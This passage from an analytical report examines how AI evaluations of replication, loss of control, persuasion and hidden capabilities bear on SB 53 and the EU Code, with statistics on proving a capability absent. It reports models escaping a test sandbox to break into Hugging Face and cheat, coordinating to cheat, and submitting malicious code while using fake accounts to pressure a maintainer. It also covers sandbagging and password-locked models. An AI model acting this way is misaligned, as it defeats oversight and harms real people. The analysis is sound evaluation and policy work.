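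Time horizons reported for real work are shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies with estimates derived from METR's chart and another capability index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam criticises extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but the comparison gives good reason not to read a horizon as the length of any job a model can do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also notes a weakness in models' judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, though the newest models came closer to the standard than those of a year before.

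A short horizon is decent evidence that a model cannot replicate, but a long one only removes that evidence. An expert witness could use a 27-hour horizon to rebut a claim that a model cannot do sustained independent work. To say that the model can replicate, the expert would need tests of the four components, preferably joined into one continuous task.

### Why ability is only half of loss of control

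California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that could do this but never tries does not evade anyone's control. A model that often tries and always fails has not evaded control either, although its developer should be worried. In simple terms, for any one task:

chance of evasion = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

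The first factor is tendency, which researchers often call propensity, and the second is ability. An elicited capability score measures only ability, because evaluators usually tell the model to do the thing they are testing. AISI's 60% came from tests in which models were given a replication task. In the same report, AISI found no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly separates danger from misalignment. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned. One that breaks rules to be helpful may be misaligned even if it poses no danger. The two risks combine when a capable model works alone towards something its operators did not intend.

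Tendency is harder to measure, partly because rare behaviour matters. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and tries to get around its controls in one of every 100,000. It would make ten attempts a day, and if 60% of them succeeded, its developer would lose control six times a day. Yet a test of a few hundred runs would hardly ever detect the behaviour.

A model's tendency to do something also depends on the situation in a way that its ability does not. A model that can open a locked file today can still do so tomorrow, but whether it tries may depend on its instructions, the difficulty of its task and whether it can finish the task honestly. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success in a capability test as proof that the system can do at least that much.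 One observed attempt likewise proves that a tendency exists, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

Evaluators measure a model's tendency to take forbidden shortcuts by giving it an ordinary goal, making such a shortcut available and counting how often the model takes it. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way and reported in a post of 28 September 2026 that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such an attack compromises a product by tampering with software it relies on. The comparison is useful because each model faced the same simulation. The absolute rate would be harder for a court to rely on because it depends on how tempting the designers made the shortcut.

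The legal need for evidence of a model's tendencies depends on how the harm would occur. If a thief steals a model and orders it to copy itself across the internet, only its ability matters, because it just has to obey. It is less clear that this is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", since the model has escaped its developer but is doing what its user wants. The word "or" supports including this case, but a developer could argue that "evading" describes something the model does on its own initiative.

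### Do public benchmarks cover these abilities?

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities and tendencies under the EU AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably it performs. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or the autonomous development of AI.

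The zero comes from counting questions, which are poorly suited to testing replication and evasion because a model does both over many steps. RepliBench tests replication, and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to test whether a model can break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A stronger criticism is that few of the tests suited to these abilities are open to outsiders. A defendant can usually rerun a question set, but not AISI's high-risk tasks, which are secret.

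Publishing more tests is not enough if the tests are bad. Caban also describes a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. A replication test with the same fault could count a model as persisting on a machine just because nobody had switched off its copy.

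### What happened during tests in 2026

The best evidence so far on models' tendencies comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that is now the subject of California's lawsuit. The attack happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. According to CSIS, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get solutions that would help them cheat. CSIS cites a timeline in which models had begun coordinating to cheat weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their way of communicating.

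The same month, in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI hacking test, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI believes that no real-world harm resulted.

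The rate of misbehaviour, ten out of 122 (8%), is probably higher than ordinary users would see. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The tasks were also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods.

The usual margin of error does not apply either, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and other agents found and used what it left. A single early run may therefore have influenced several later ones.

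AISI also could not tell exactly when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they took the situation to be fictional. Its initial analysis found mixed evidence. In October, AISI published a separate investigation into how alignment failures, in which a model does not reliably act as intended, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic did its own analysis of the model's alignment.

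These doubts hardly weaken the results as evidence of ability, because the models carried out the actions whatever they believed, and the setting was more realistic than any practice network. The doubts matter a great deal for tendency, because a model that attacks a stranger it mistakes for part of a game has a different fault from one that knows the stranger is real, and clearer instructions may remove the first fault.

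### Does an event inside a test count in law?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

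That last branch applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is sensible because developers build tests to elicit deception. If they had to report an incident every time a model deceived them in a test, the most diligent testers would have the most incidents on record.

The exclusion depends on the test's purpose, so it does not cover everything a model does while being tested. OpenAI's evaluation concerned hacking, and nothing suggests it was meant to make models deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not cover what happened. But an attorney general relying on this branch would still have to show that a model deceived the developer. Hiding the activity from the developer's monitoring would be deceptive, but breaking through a barrier is not obviously so.

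AISI's incident fits the wording less well. The fake accounts were deceptive, but the target was a software maintainer and the controls belonged to AISI, which is not a frontier developer. There was also no barrier between the agents and the internet. A developer could argue that the model exceeded its task but did not evade a control, because nobody had imposed the relevant control. The argument is rather technical, but it shows why a test's written instructions may become evidence. If an evaluator has explicitly told a model what it may not do, a court can compare the model's conduct with that rule.

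An event that is not a reportable incident can still affect a developer's other duties. Catastrophic risk depends on what is foreseeable, and a harmless escape is relevant to whether a harmful one was. SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that saw a model break out of one test and then ran a similar test with the same protections would have trouble defending the decision to run it, even if it did not have to report the first escape.

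The EU Code's description of loss of control is simpler, with no minimum number of injuries and no exception for tests. A developer could still argue that it regained control within days and that the risk has to be systemic.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Persuasion is the easiest of these abilities to test on real people, since researchers can ethically try to change someone's mind about a tax policy. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a model that argues for a position or to do something else as a control, and everyone rates the statement again.

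The effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the control group. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked with the model, and from 40 to 43 among the rest. The model's effect is nine points, because agreement rose three points without it. If the averages are 46 and 43 a month later, three points of the effect remain, or a third.

The largest experiment of this kind is AISI's study of conversational AI, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The setup optimised most for persuasion moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions to the model by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. A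 month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is probably its most relevant finding for law. An experiment that records only the change in opinion would score a model the same whether it persuaded people with true or false arguments.

Smaller experiments have looked at models with a hidden aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured belief change in 1,035 people, mainly using GPT-4o, but took its ratings immediately after the conversation, so some participants may have gone along with the model for the moment without changing their minds. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), one group talked with a manipulative agent and another did the same while an interface pointed out its tactics. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's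 goal in the first group and 3.3 points in the second.

The 12-point difference is good evidence that the warnings worked. The 15.3-point change is weaker evidence of what the agent can do, because both groups talked with it and there was no comparison group without an agent. Individual results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the first group moved away from the agent's goal.

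### From a changed opinion to "strategic distortion"

Harmful manipulation under the EU Code involves strategic distortion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a change of opinion alone does not establish it. An ordinary persuasion score does not distinguish distortion from good argument, seldom includes behaviour and does not measure scale.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) addressed the first two gaps. More than 10,000 people in Britain, India and the United States took part in tests on public policy, finance and health. Some talked with a model, and a comparison group read information on flip cards. The study measured whether participants' beliefs changed and whether they then took the action the model was promoting. It separately measured how often the model used manipulative behaviour, to distinguish its tendency to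 manipulate from its ability to do so.

The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. Results differed between subjects and between countries. More frequent manipulative behaviour was not consistently more successful, so counting manipulative sentences in transcripts is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

The study's definition of a changed belief shows how much a cutoff can matter. For people who start out opposed to the model's goal, the researchers count a "flip" when a rating crosses 50. A move from 45 to 55 is therefore a flip, but a move from 5 to 45, which is four times as large, is not. That may be the right choice for an election, where only the side a person ends up on counts, but it probably isn't for a decision about how much money to risk on an investment.

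The largest remaining gap is evidence that models can persuade people at scale. Study participants are paid to read a model's messages, but most voters would close the window. CSIS similarly notes that AI can produce large amounts of propaganda but doesn't supply an audience or a place on the platforms where people would see it. Opponents can also use models, and the effects of two campaigns might largely cancel out. But a company with a billion users already has an audience, and an effect of one or two points could decide a close election.

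A general sample reveals little about how high-stakes decision-makers, such as a minister or a bank's chief executive, would respond, since they have advisers and reasons for suspicion. They may also have a long relationship with an AI assistant they trust, which a single conversation cannot imitate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided extreme and high-stakes harms to protect participants, and acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate manipulation where more is at risk. Researchers could not ethically run experiments to close that gap.

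### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking and biological weapons. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would instead deal with through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The new version also requires the risk in a tracked category to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because it usually works slowly and through other people's decisions, and a company can watch for influence campaigns and close the accounts behind them.

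The objection is that some results of persuasion are irreversible. A country won't rerun a national election because a chatbot misled voters, and the vote may be over by the time investigators find an influence campaign. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so it still has to assess this risk for models it offers in Europe. A developer's choice of tracked categories does not limit its legal duties, but it may affect how much practice the developer has had at measuring the risk.

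### Which tests come closest to the law?

Of the three, replication tests match their legal description best, because replication is a definite act with a visible result, and evaluators can make the tasks more realistic by joining the components together. The main weakness is that the state laws do not mention replication, so a lawyer has to connect it to evading control.

Persuasion tests come second. They use real people and control groups, so they provide better causal evidence than tests for autonomous replication or loss of control. But they mostly measure how a single conversation affects a stated opinion, while the Code covers distortion at scale or among an institution's leaders. A developer could use a well-run null result to argue that its model is no more persuasive than a leaflet, but a regulator would find it much harder to use a positive result to establish a systemic risk.

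Loss of control ranks last because the legal question is whether a model would evade its developer, and most tests measure only whether it could. Tests of a model's tendency to evade control produce rates that may not hold outside the simulation. This ranking covers only planned tests. The records of the Hugging Face attack are more persuasive than any score as proof that a particular model can and sometimes does get past its controls, but they would be almost useless to a developer trying to prove that its next model will stay within them.

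## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent?

No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do a task, although one success proves that it can. Failures only put a likely upper limit on its success rate. If the model succeeds in k of n attempts, evaluators need to know how high its true success rate, p, could still be before they rule the capability out.

The calculation is short when k is zero. If the attempts are independent, a model with success rate p fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators find the rate at which this probability is 5%:

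(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model with success rate p has a 5% chance of failing all n attempts, a model with a higher rate would fail them all less than 5% of the time. Evaluators who see no successes in n attempts can therefore reject rates above p at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects not observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

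| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10% |

A single success makes the requirement stricter. Evaluators who see one success need 473 attempts, not 299, to put the rate below 1%.

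Tests of long tasks often have only about ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. These averages are more informative than the count of finished attacks because they include the partial progress in failed attempts.

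### When does a small rate matter?

Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a developer makes n attempts and all fail, it still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate that would give n more attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of any success is below 10%, the developer needs about 28 failed attempts, with no successes, for each attempt the attacker could make.

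The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts at one task in ten and never succeeds at the other nine. Its average success rate is still one in 1,000, but an attacker who needs one particular task would succeed only about 10% of the time after 1,000 attempts, because the model can't do nine out of ten tasks. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) finds more generally that using an average rate overstates what repeated attempts achieve when tasks differ in difficulty.

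*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly if enough of them are nearly impossible. For example, if the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a model fails all of nine attempts on a tenth of them. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, it would do so on only 0.2%.

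This is less reassuring if the attacker can choose the task. Someone satisfied with success at any one of the ten tasks could make 100 attempts at each and again have a 63% chance of success. That chance could be higher for an attacker who learns from failures, and would be much lower for one whose account is closed after the third suspicious request.

The number of users matters too, because a test may include a few thousand queries while a released model handles billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*) tried to forecast rare behaviour without running a test of that size. They estimated each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even when the behaviour had not appeared in testing. From the ten highest probabilities, they extrapolated to the query most likely to produce the behaviour in a much larger set. When they used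 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This method gets more information from each query than counting passes and fails. But it assumes that real users send the same kinds of query as the testers. A factor of ten is also a wide margin if a threshold is at 1%, and such probabilities are much easier to estimate for a short answer than for a 20-hour attack.

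### Why 300 runs may not be 300 trials

Evaluators often run each task several times, since writing new tasks is expensive. Suppose they have 30 tasks, run each one ten times and see no successes. Treating the results as 300 independent trials would put the success rate below 1%. But if a model fails a task because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail that task the other nine times too.

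The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task. The within-task correlation, ρ, is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if a task always gives the same result. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

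*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns that putting the smaller number into the zero-success formula is only an approximate correction. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. For the same 30 tasks, it gives a bound of about 3.4%. The two methods' bounds differ noticeably, but both are several times the original 1%.

When every attempt fails, evaluators can't estimate the correlation between attempts at the same task from those results. They can use an estimate from easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, or assume the worst case, in which each task counts only once. Under that assumption, failures on thirty tasks would put the success rate below 9.5%, and an opposing expert would probably argue for that figure.

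Clustering also affects tests in which the model often succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average score was about 48% whichever way they analysed the data. The standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, was 7.3 percentage points when they took the tasks into account and 2.5 when they treated all 400 runs as independent. Their formula explains why extra runs help so little:

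variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the variance within tasks. If the claim is about these 20 tasks and no others, extra runs can make the estimate as precise as evaluators like. But a claim about "expert-level assistance" covers many tasks that nobody tested, so evaluators need to test more tasks.

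Questions can be related even if the model answers each one only once. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on a reading test was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, because many of them were about the same passages.

Kaur argues that a red-teaming campaign in which an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, is one trial, not 100. Kaur also cites the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

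### What do published evaluations support?

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided test. Evaluators set a safety threshold, p₀, and assume that the model's true success rate is at least that high. They conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if the results would be very unlikely on that assumption. With no successes and a 5% error rate, this test requires 59 attempts for a threshold of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

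Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it arrives and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. This test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators must fix the stopping rule beforehand, because if they can stop whenever the results look good, they will eventually get the answer they want.

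Testing several capabilities again raises the number of attempts needed. If evaluators test four and accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each, the risk of at least one mistake could be as high as 20%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this problem, divides the 5% by four. Each capability then needs about 436 attempts without a success, instead of 299, to show that its success rate is below 1%.

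*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, warns that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks. The warning applies to findings that a model is dangerous, because a stricter standard makes any finding harder to reach. It is compatible with the Bonferroni correction above, which protects the public by making it harder to find that a capability is absent.

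Kaur examined eight public test suites, most of which measure whether a model produces harmful output. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result could rule out a rate of 1% if the prompts were independent. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. On the largest, which has 2,100 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 12% of the time. On AdvBench, a well-known suite of 520 prompts, it would do so 59% of the time.

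These suites are therefore much less useful for rare failures than for common ones. Developers could make their results easier to interpret by publishing a few more figures. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave enough information to correct for clustering.

### Gaps between easy and hard tests

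The bounds so far concern one level of difficulty. A developer also needs to know when a model's ability crosses a threshold, and can miss the crossing if it has no tests near that level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents this problem by placing tests on a scale of increasing danger and estimating a model's ability as the highest level at which it passes a test. The paper assumes that a model can't pass a test beyond its ability, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

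If the tests just above a threshold are equally sensitive, the chance of missing a crossing is:

chance of a miss = e^(−r × d)

Here d is how far the model has passed the threshold, and r is how sensitive the tests in that range are. For a model one unit past the threshold, a sensitivity of 2 gives a 14% chance of missing the crossing, and a sensitivity of 0.5 gives 61%. With no tests in the range, r is zero and the evaluators are certain to miss the crossing, even if they repeat their easier tests thousands of times. As the model improves, the estimate stays the same and the error grows until the model reaches the next test.

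Bova and colleagues' results come from theory and simulation, so they can't show how large the error is for any real set of tests. The researchers recommend balancing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. AISI's hacking tests had reached their limit by this spring. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI allowed for clustering by resampling both tasks and runs to calculate its margins of error, but the results still put no useful upper limit on how long a task the model could complete.

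### Errors that more attempts do not reduce

All these calculations assume that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Suppose that poor prompts or missing tools would make a capable model fail an entire test one time in five. Evaluators would then wrongly clear such a model at least 20% of the time, whether they ran 299 attempts or 299,000. The rule of three would still give an upper bound on the success rate of 1% after 299 failures and 0.001% after 299,000.

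Failures on the wrong tasks can also reveal little about a capability. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can guarantee anything about the whole family of tasks. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial plant. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

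Evaluators can estimate how often a test misses a capability by running it on a model known to have that capability, which is called a positive control. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts to provide as much evidence.

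Medical researchers face the same issue with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported cases to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. AISI similarly wants any argument that a system is incapable of causing serious harm to include evidence that elicitation was not weak. It adds that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

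### Who should bear the risk of error?

Evaluators can err by clearing a model that has the capability (a miss) or by flagging one that doesn't (a false alarm). Suppose a success rate of 1% is dangerous and 0.1% is acceptable.

| Rule for clearing a model | Misses a model with a 1% rate | Flags a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in 59 attempts | 55% | 6% |
| No successes in 299 attempts | 5% | 26% |
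| At most one success in 473 attempts | 5% | 8% |

A developer that wants its model to pass has a reason to choose the shortest test, which passes a dangerous model more than half the time. A test with 299 attempts rarely passes a dangerous model, but it fails about a quarter of acceptable ones. A longer test that allows one success fails fewer acceptable models without passing more dangerous ones, so the extra attempts also benefit a developer whose model is safe.

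A test with the usual 80% statistical power has a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the size it was designed to detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a risk no higher than 5% for safety tests, because overlooking a catastrophic capability is worse than a needless delay. It also recommends equivalence testing, in which evaluators show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

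Kaur bases the number of failed attempts required on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. The failed attempts would then have to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of attempts and an acceptable one in 0.5%, this takes 915 independent attempts, all of them failures. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

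A test can also be too small to settle a dispute. Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a 1% success rate and a model succeeds twice in 200 independent attempts. At 95% confidence, the developer can show only that the true rate is below about 3.1%, and the regulator can show only that it is above about 0.2%, so neither has proved its case. Because the observed rate is exactly 1%, these results give a judge little reason to favour either side, even under the lower civil standard. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the law forbids release until the developer proves that the rate is below 1%, but the developer avoids the penalty if the regulator must first prove that the rate is above 1%.

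## How far can a test fall short of what a model can do?

Even 2,995 failed attempts are weak evidence if the evaluators gave the model a poor prompt or stopped it too early. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what someone could get it to do. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the most a model can do. Evaluators can only try harder and see how much the score rises, which gives a minimum for the gap.

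*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published claims about AI capabilities, argues that a claim that doesn't describe the test setup is a claim about only one test configuration. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks for AI agents, changing the setup affected results much more than changing the model version.

### Where does the gap come from?

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Leading models now reason in steps without being told, so adding those words no longer produces such a gain, but the effect of a prompt is still hard to predict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a range of instructions on several models, and even apparently irrelevant instructions sometimes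 raised scores.

Scaffolds and tools help most when they supply something the model lacks. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the software faults in the SWE-bench benchmark when researchers gave it only files found by a search. It fixed 12.5% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search, edit and run code.

The gains from better scaffolding and tools can also be small. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A scaffold that proposed several next steps and let the model choose the best one raised its hacking scores by no more than four percentage points. Giving the model a web browser also helped little. It made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

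Computing time per attempt probably matters more for current models. Evaluators usually limit it by capping the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

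*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and Harvard, examined six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It warns that fixed compute budgets may miss more of what models can do as they advance. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's estimate that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore cuts agents off during the longest and hardest tasks.

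More computing time does not always help. On a medical benchmark, all the models reached their highest scores within the standard budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests with extended reasoning than without it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of companies' safety practices. Evaluators should run both settings and use the higher score.

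Evaluators also have to limit how many tokens a model can use. AISI and Irregular plotted the cost per success against the token budget. The cost falls at first, because more attempts succeed, and rises once extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for an evaluator who wants to save money, but an attacker who needs only one success might spend more.

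A low limit can still be useful for comparing models. AISI caps some hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. But comparisons can also mislead if models use their budgets differently. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models solved few more hacking puzzles after about 50 uses of a tool, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new ones after 800.

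The number of attempts allowed also limits what a test can show. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be practical against downloaded code, but probably not against a live system. OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts, and Meta reported results for up to 30.

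Refusals can reduce a score to zero even when the model can answer the questions. The released gpt-oss scored 0% on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The released model never refused on the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not raise the score there.

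The biology result combines two kinds of fine-tuning (further training), one to remove refusals and one to improve skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the score on harder puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model still completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model had already had extensive agent training, so a less thoroughly trained model might gain more.

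Finally, people find ways to get better results from a model after its release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by November Microsoft researchers had raised its score on American medical licensing questions from 81.4% to 90.2%. They did this without retraining the model, by choosing better examples for the prompt and combining several answers. This example is also old, but the 2026 work on computing budgets similarly got more out of models that had been available for up to a year.

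### Can evaluators recover an ability that researchers have hidden?

A higher score on a later test proves that the first score was too low, but evaluators still don't know how much ability remains undiscovered. Researchers can find out by hiding a known ability themselves. They train a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password, then measure how much of the ability people can recover without it.

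*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning needed very little data. When the task was to write a long answer, such as a computer program, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each contains less information.

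The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. If they were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, performance stayed lower however many the researchers used. Without good demonstrations, the researchers could still recover most of the ability by rewarding good answers, provided the model's starting answers were good enough. This is a problem for tests of very advanced abilities, because evaluators may have nothing to train a model on if no available expert can demonstrate the ability or reliably judge it.

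Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder experiment in 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to work out which two. Prompting was unreliable, because one of the two gained less from it than some of the other three did. Training on one correct demonstration of the task recovered the full ability in both, but the testers ran out of time to try it on one of them and confirmed that result only after the exercise.

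Other training worked less well. Teaching the models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden ability, and training on a different task failed when a model hid its ability on only one task. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill may therefore need correct examples of that skill or a close substitute, which is awkward in biology.

Two successes in two attempts are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that works only 22% of the time. Both models came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues also caution that passwords may be easier to overcome than other causes of hidden ability.

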